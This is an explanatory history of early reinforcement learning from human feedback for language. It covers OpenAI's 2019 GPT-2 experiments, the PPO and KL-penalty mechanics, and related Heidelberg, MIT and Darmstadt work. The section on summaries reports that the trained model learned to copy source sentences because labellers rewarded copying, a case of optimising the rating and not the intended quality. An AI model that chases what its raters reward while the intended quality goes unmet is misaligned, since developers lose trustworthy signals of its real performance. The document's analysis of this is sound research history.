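OpenAI's method for language grew out of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), its joint project with DeepMind, in which a reward model learned from people's choices between video clips. Three of the 2019 language paper's eight authors, Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, had also worked on the 2017 paper. In the 2019 paper, Ziegler and colleagues kept the design but used text instead of video clips. They tried it on two style tasks (continuing a story cheerfully, or with vivid physical detail) and two summarising tasks (Reddit posts and news articles).

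### From four continuations to a trained policy

The generator was a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, which OpenAI had trained to predict the next token of web pages. For the style tasks, the researchers first trained it further on books. For the summaries, they gave it no examples and simply put "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", after the text and let the model continue.

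1. The model writes four continuations of the same text.
2. A labeller picks the best one.
3. The researchers train a reward model to predict these choices.
4. PPO trains the policy to raise the predicted reward minus the KL penalty.
5. In some runs, labellers also judge the changing policy's outputs, and the researchers retrain the reward model on all the labels collected so far.

Offering four continuations makes better use of the labeller's time, since reading the prompt takes as long for two options as for four. The reward model's loss for one choice is

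loss = −log( exp r(x, y_b) / Σᵢ exp r(x, yᵢ) )

where y_b is the continuation the labeller picked and the sum covers all four. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign.) Suppose the reward model gives one continuation 1.0 and the others 0. It then predicts that the labeller will pick the first with a probability of 2.72/5.72 = 0.48. The loss is 0.74 if the labeller does so and 1.74 if the labeller picks one of the others. With only two options, this is the Bradley–Terry loss that the Heidelberg group used.

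The reward model starts as a copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer that outputs a single number, so it can use what GPT-2 learned about grammar, topic and tone even before training on labels begins. The researchers also tried using one network as both reward model and policy, but couldn't get this to work. The policy trained on two million samples and the reward model on at most 60,000 labels, so keeping the shared network good at both tasks meant repeating the labels until it overfitted them.

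OpenAI lowered the sampling temperature to 0.5 or 0.7, much as the Heidelberg group had done. But OpenAI built the lower temperature into the starting model, so the KL penalty measured how far the fine-tuned model moved from this lower-temperature version of GPT-2.

#### How PPO limits each update

PPO gets several updates out of each batch of samples. The REINFORCE formula assumes that the current policy wrote the samples, which stops being true after the first update. PPO therefore compares each token's probability now with its probability when the policy wrote it, and maximises

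min( k · A, clip(k, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

Here k is the new probability divided by the old one. A is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the outcome was than the critic predicted. The clip function keeps k between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is usually 0.2. If a token had a probability of 0.10, raising it above 0.12 brings no further gain when the token was good, and neither does lowering it below 0.08 when the token was bad. Ziegler and colleagues went through each batch of 512 or 1,024 samples four times.

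This limit applies to one batch at a time. Training on two million samples takes thousands of batches, and small steps can add up to a very different model. The method therefore also needs the KL penalty, which always compares the policy with the starting model.

#### Adjusting the penalty and collecting fresh labels

Runs with the same penalty β sometimes ended at very different distances from the starting model, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks, the researchers therefore chose a target for the KL divergence and adjusted β during training:

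e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β ← β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

The target divergence was 10 for cheerful text and 6 for descriptive text. If the divergence reached 15 with a target of 10, the relative error of 0.5 would be capped at 0.2, and β would rise by 2%. In *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course on post-training, Lambert notes that an early variant of PPO had already doubled or halved its penalty to keep the divergence near a target. Developers who still use the penalty have mostly gone back to a small fixed β.

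Fresh labels are meant to keep the reward model reliable as the policy's text changes. In runs that used them, the number required before sample n was

N₀ + (N − N₀) · (1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

where N₀ is the number collected before training and N the final total. Halfway through, labellers had to have supplied 75% of the later labels. Training paused if they fell behind. The researchers retrained the reward model 19 times per run, each time starting again from GPT-2.

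### Five thousand choices were enough for style

The researchers first used a simulated rater, as most of the translation experiments had. The rater was a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, and it always picked the most positive continuation. With a smaller version of GPT-2, training the policy with a reward model learned from 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices worked nearly as well as training it directly on the classifier's scores. By the same measure, the Heidelberg reward model had achieved only about a fifth of the possible gain.

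For the real tests, Ziegler and colleagues hired labellers through Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Labellers preferred continuations from a model trained on 5,000 choices to the original model's for 88% of excerpts when asked for cheerful text and 86% when asked for descriptive text. (Each figure covers 1,024 excerpts, each judged by a majority vote of three labellers.) In one example, the characters walk up to a police station counter. The original GPT-2 had them ask to speak to an officer, while the trained model had the constable stand up and smile, pleased to see them.

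On the style tasks, a model trained on 20,000 choices did about as well as one trained on 5,000, and labels collected in advance worked as well as labels collected during training. The researchers suggest that style needs few labels because language models can learn to recognise sentiment from very few examples. If so, the reward model mostly had to learn from the labels which of the distinctions GPT-2 could already make were relevant.

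Labellers also preferred the model trained on people's choices to one trained on the review classifier, for 77% of excerpts. The classifier was a fairly weak baseline, though, because it had learned from product reviews and the excerpts came from fiction. In the Heidelberg experiments, people did not compare a model trained on human feedback with one trained on an automatic substitute.

### With 60,000 choices, the model learned to copy

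The summaries were harder to judge and to learn. The table shows how often labellers preferred the model trained on 60,000 labels, with new ones collected during training, to each alternative.

| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained on reference summaries | 97% | 80% |
| GPT-2 trained on references, then on 60,000 labels | 80% | 74% |
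| The human-written reference summaries | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |
| Same method, 60,000 labels collected in advance | 64% | 65% |
| Same method, 30,000 labels | 40% | 62% |
| Same method, 15,000 labels | 79% | 47% |

Labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones on 96% of posts, but they preferred the first three sentences of the post on 97%. They evidently liked text taken straight from the source, and the trained model copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news.

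The fine-tuned policy copied selectively. Overall, 28% of its summaries began with the post's first three words, but only 0.2% did when the post opened with something like "hi" or "okay". The original GPT-2 also skipped these openings, so the policy may have learned only to copy from the reward model, and not where to copy from.

Copying did make the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 Reddit and 30 news summaries from each model. The model trained on human feedback made only supported statements in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news ones, compared with 8 and 19 for the model trained on reference summaries. That second model paraphrased more, but often swapped names or joined sentences that didn't belong together.

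The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccurate summaries and didn't mention copying. Checking whether a sentence appears in the source is also much faster than checking whether a paraphrase is right. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that labellers rewarded something different from the quality the model was meant to learn. They hadn't noticed, they say, because they were rushing to collect labels during training. They suggest asking people to describe or correct a summary's faults instead of asking them to choose between summaries with different flaws. Such corrections are close to the post-edits that the Heidelberg group had hoped to replace with scores.

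The ranking was different on ROUGE, an automatic metric that scores a summary by the word sequences it shares with a reference. The model trained on references scored higher on both datasets (11.9 against 11.2 on Reddit, 31.1 against 28.7 on news). ROUGE scores alone would therefore have suggested that the labels helped less than references, whereas the labellers' judgments alone suggested that the model wrote better than people. Those judgments were also partly circular, since the same workforce had supplied the training labels, and the researchers themselves call this kind of evaluation "perilous".

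The evidence that fresh labels helped is weaker than it appears. The model with fresh labels won about 65% of comparisons against the one without. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, but its table gives 64%.) But on Reddit posts, doubling the labels from 30,000 to 60,000 apparently made the model worse, since the model with 60,000 won only 40% of comparisons against the one with 30,000. Differences between training runs probably explain this, and they could also explain much of the advantage of fresh labels.

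### A summariser from Darmstadt in the same month

Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, also learned a reward for summaries from human judgments. They used existing ratings of summaries of 500 news articles. Each article had four machine-written summaries and one written by a person, and five crowd workers had rated each summary. By these ratings, more than half of the summaries with high ROUGE scores were not good.

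The researchers turned the ratings into pairs and trained a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss. The table shows how closely the model's scores followed the human ratings for each way of processing the text. BERT is a language model that Google had pretrained on a large amount of text, and the researchers left its weights unchanged.

| Reward model | Loss on ratings | Loss on pairs |
|---|---|---|
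| Convolutional and recurrent network | 0.311 | 0.318 |
| Averages of word vectors, recurrent network | 0.313 | 0.354 |
| BERT | 0.487 | 0.505 |

They then used the BERT version to train two summarisers. One selects sentences from the article. In a test with 30 articles, five people gave its summaries an average of 2.52 out of 3, compared with 2.27 for the best earlier system. The other selects sentences and rephrases them with a second network. Replacing its ROUGE reward with the learned one raised its average from 1.75 to 2.20 in a test with three people and 20 articles, although its ROUGE scores fell. Both tests were small, but the Heidelberg study had no such human evaluation.

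Reinforcement learning trained only the choice of sentences. A policy that only chooses sentences can't learn to write gibberish, so Böhm and colleagues needed no KL penalty. They added some rules by hand, including a bonus for picking any of an article's first three sentences. The system that rephrased sentences also stopped at 1.2 times the length of the reference summary, so it used a little information from the references.

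OpenAI fairly calls the Darmstadt paper concurrent work, since both papers went online in September 2019, the Darmstadt one first. OpenAI's reference list already lists it as a conference paper, so reviewers had accepted it by then, and the Darmstadt researchers must have finished the main experiments well before OpenAI's announcement. Ziegler and colleagues describe the Darmstadt paper as the more detailed study of news summaries, and their own as broader and larger in scale.

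### The parts side by side

| Part | Heidelberg 2018 | MIT 2019 | OpenAI 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | Recurrent translation system, trained on 5.9 million sentence pairs | Recurrent chatbot with under 100 million parameters, trained on film or Reddit dialogue | GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, trained on web pages |
| Source and number of judgments | About 16,000 student ratings of 800 translations; in a second version, comparisons of 400 pairs | Signals in users' replies, from 14,232 logged exchanges | Paid labellers' choices: 5,000 for style, up to 60,000 for summaries |
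| Reward model | Small separate network, trained mostly on simulated BLEU scores | None; formulas written by the researchers | Copy of GPT-2 with a new final layer |
| Learning rule | REINFORCE with average-reward baseline | Q-learning and Ψ-learning on the log | PPO on new samples |
| Restraint on drift | Low sampling temperature, early stopping | KL penalty | KL penalty |
| Fresh judgments during training | No | No | In some runs |
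| Evaluation by people | None | 718 ratings after live chats | Majority votes of three labellers on 1,024 texts per comparison |

The Heidelberg students gave more than three times as many ratings as OpenAI's style models needed, but all of these ratings concerned the same 800 translations. OpenAI usually asked one person about each set of four texts and sent 5% of the sets to five people, so 60,000 labels cover about 50,000 sets and 200,000 summaries. This makes the judgments of each text less reliable but provides far more texts to learn from. The Heidelberg group could have spread its ratings in the same way, though it would then have learned less about how much the raters agreed.

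The pretrained reward model was a more important change. The Darmstadt experiment used the same ratings for every design, and BERT raised the correlation with human judgments to 0.51, from about 0.35 at best without it. The weakest of the three designs combined convolutions with a recurrent network, as the Heidelberg reward model did. A network that has to learn what good text looks like from so few judgments is at a great disadvantage, which is why the Heidelberg group had to rely so heavily on simulated scores.

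Pretraining was partly a matter of scale, since it depends on large models and a lot of text, but it also changed what human feedback could do. The Heidelberg system had already learned to translate from millions of reference translations, and the ratings helped it adapt to a new kind of text. GPT-2 had never been trained to summarise. OpenAI used the same method for all four tasks, changing mainly the instructions to labellers, whereas the Heidelberg reward model was designed for pairs of sentences in two languages.

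The MIT chatbots differed from OpenAI's method in kind, because their rewards were written by hand, and also in scale. Their modest size was partly a choice. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques and colleagues mention transformers, the design behind GPT-2, as a powerful alternative. They kept recurrent networks with separate levels for words and messages because they hoped to train each level separately later.

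The remaining differences matter less. REINFORCE has since performed about as well as PPO on pretrained language models. The Cambridge telephone system had already updated its reward model with fresh ratings in 2016, and OpenAI's own evidence that fresh labels help is uncertain. Human evaluation required only another round of work from the students in Heidelberg, not a new technique.

### What each group took from the others

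The Heidelberg group's clearest borrowing was from Christiano and colleagues. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* introduces its pairwise loss with the words "Following Christiano et al. (2017)" and uses the same formula. The group had already trained translation systems on simulated comparisons in 2016, and had a neural version in April 2017, two months before Christiano and colleagues' paper on robots and Atari games appeared. From that paper, it adopted the step of fitting a reward model to the comparisons. The group also noted that its judgments came from a fixed log, whereas Christiano and colleagues had collected theirs while the policy learned.

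Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI also credit Jaques's 2017 and 2019 papers for the KL penalty, and the mathematics matches.

The only documented link between the Heidelberg work and OpenAI's method is a citation. OpenAI's paper lists "Kreutzer et al. (2018)" among experiments that used human evaluations as rewards, and describes it as off-policy reward learning for translation. Kreutzer was the first author of two papers that year, and the reference list includes the study with student raters but not the eBay paper. The citation shows that OpenAI's researchers knew of the study when they wrote their paper, but not that it influenced their design. The most obvious similarity between the two systems is that both train a reward model on comparisons and then use reinforcement learning against it. Both groups took this approach from Christiano and colleagues, and Christiano and two of his co-authors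 worked on OpenAI's project, so this shared source is enough to explain the resemblance.

The same caution applies to OpenAI's other citations of language research, such as the Maryland experiments with simulated raters, the Alexa chatbot with a learned reward, and Facebook's work on teachers' comments.

Jaques and colleagues at MIT also cited Christiano and colleagues, but as an example of what to avoid, writing that asking people to press a button to show their preferences does not scale. OpenAI then combined the MIT group's penalty with the kind of explicit feedback the group had rejected.

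Böhm and colleagues took the term "bandit feedback" from the Heidelberg work and cited the student rating study for the idea that comparisons are cheap to collect. The Heidelberg work more strongly influenced the defence of REINFORCE in *Back to Basics* (2024).

#### How academic was the academic work?

Companies had a part in much of this research. The eBay study by Kreutzer and colleagues came out of an internship, and *Sequence Tutor* had authors at Google Brain. Amazon helped run the 2017 competition, and its development centre in Germany gave Kreutzer and colleagues a research cooperation grant, which they acknowledge in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* alongside money from the German Research Foundation.

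The Heidelberg study closest to RLHF is an exception, acknowledging only the German Research Foundation and a university internship programme. Its raters were students. The companies mostly contributed data, money and problems to solve. The researchers published their methods, so anyone, including OpenAI, could use them.

### How histories of RLHF place these studies

Short histories of RLHF usually go from robots and games straight to OpenAI's work on language models. Lambert's slide on RLHF before language models, for example, starts with TAMER, a 2008 system in which people scored an agent's actions, and continues with Christiano and colleagues and then Ziegler and colleagues. This line of descent is accurate, since each step built on work of the same kind, but it is less useful as a record of who had already tried human feedback on language.

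The MIT work receives more credit because its KL penalty is still used. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that researchers first applied such a penalty to dialogue agents, well before large language models became popular. In the lecture, he mixes up the papers, citing the 2017 one for dialogue agents and the 2020 one for fine-tuning pretrained models. The 2017 paper was about melodies and molecules, and the 2020 paper was about chatbots. He also calls OpenAI's paper the first to apply RLHF to language models. That is right if "language models" means large pretrained models, but the Heidelberg study came first if the term also includes neural translation systems.

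In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) examine the history of optimising preferences and stress that costs, rewards and preferences are different things. This distinction is useful for understanding the MIT chatbots, because their reward was only the researchers' guess at people's preferences.

Rafailov and colleagues gave the Heidelberg study a more prominent place in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a popular way to train language models on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its related work section cites the study for translation, beside OpenAI's papers on summaries, as an example of fine-tuning large language models on human preferences. This description overstates the Heidelberg model, which was an ordinary translation system. It is also misleading about the feedback, because the model's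 best result with human feedback came from ratings rather than comparisons.
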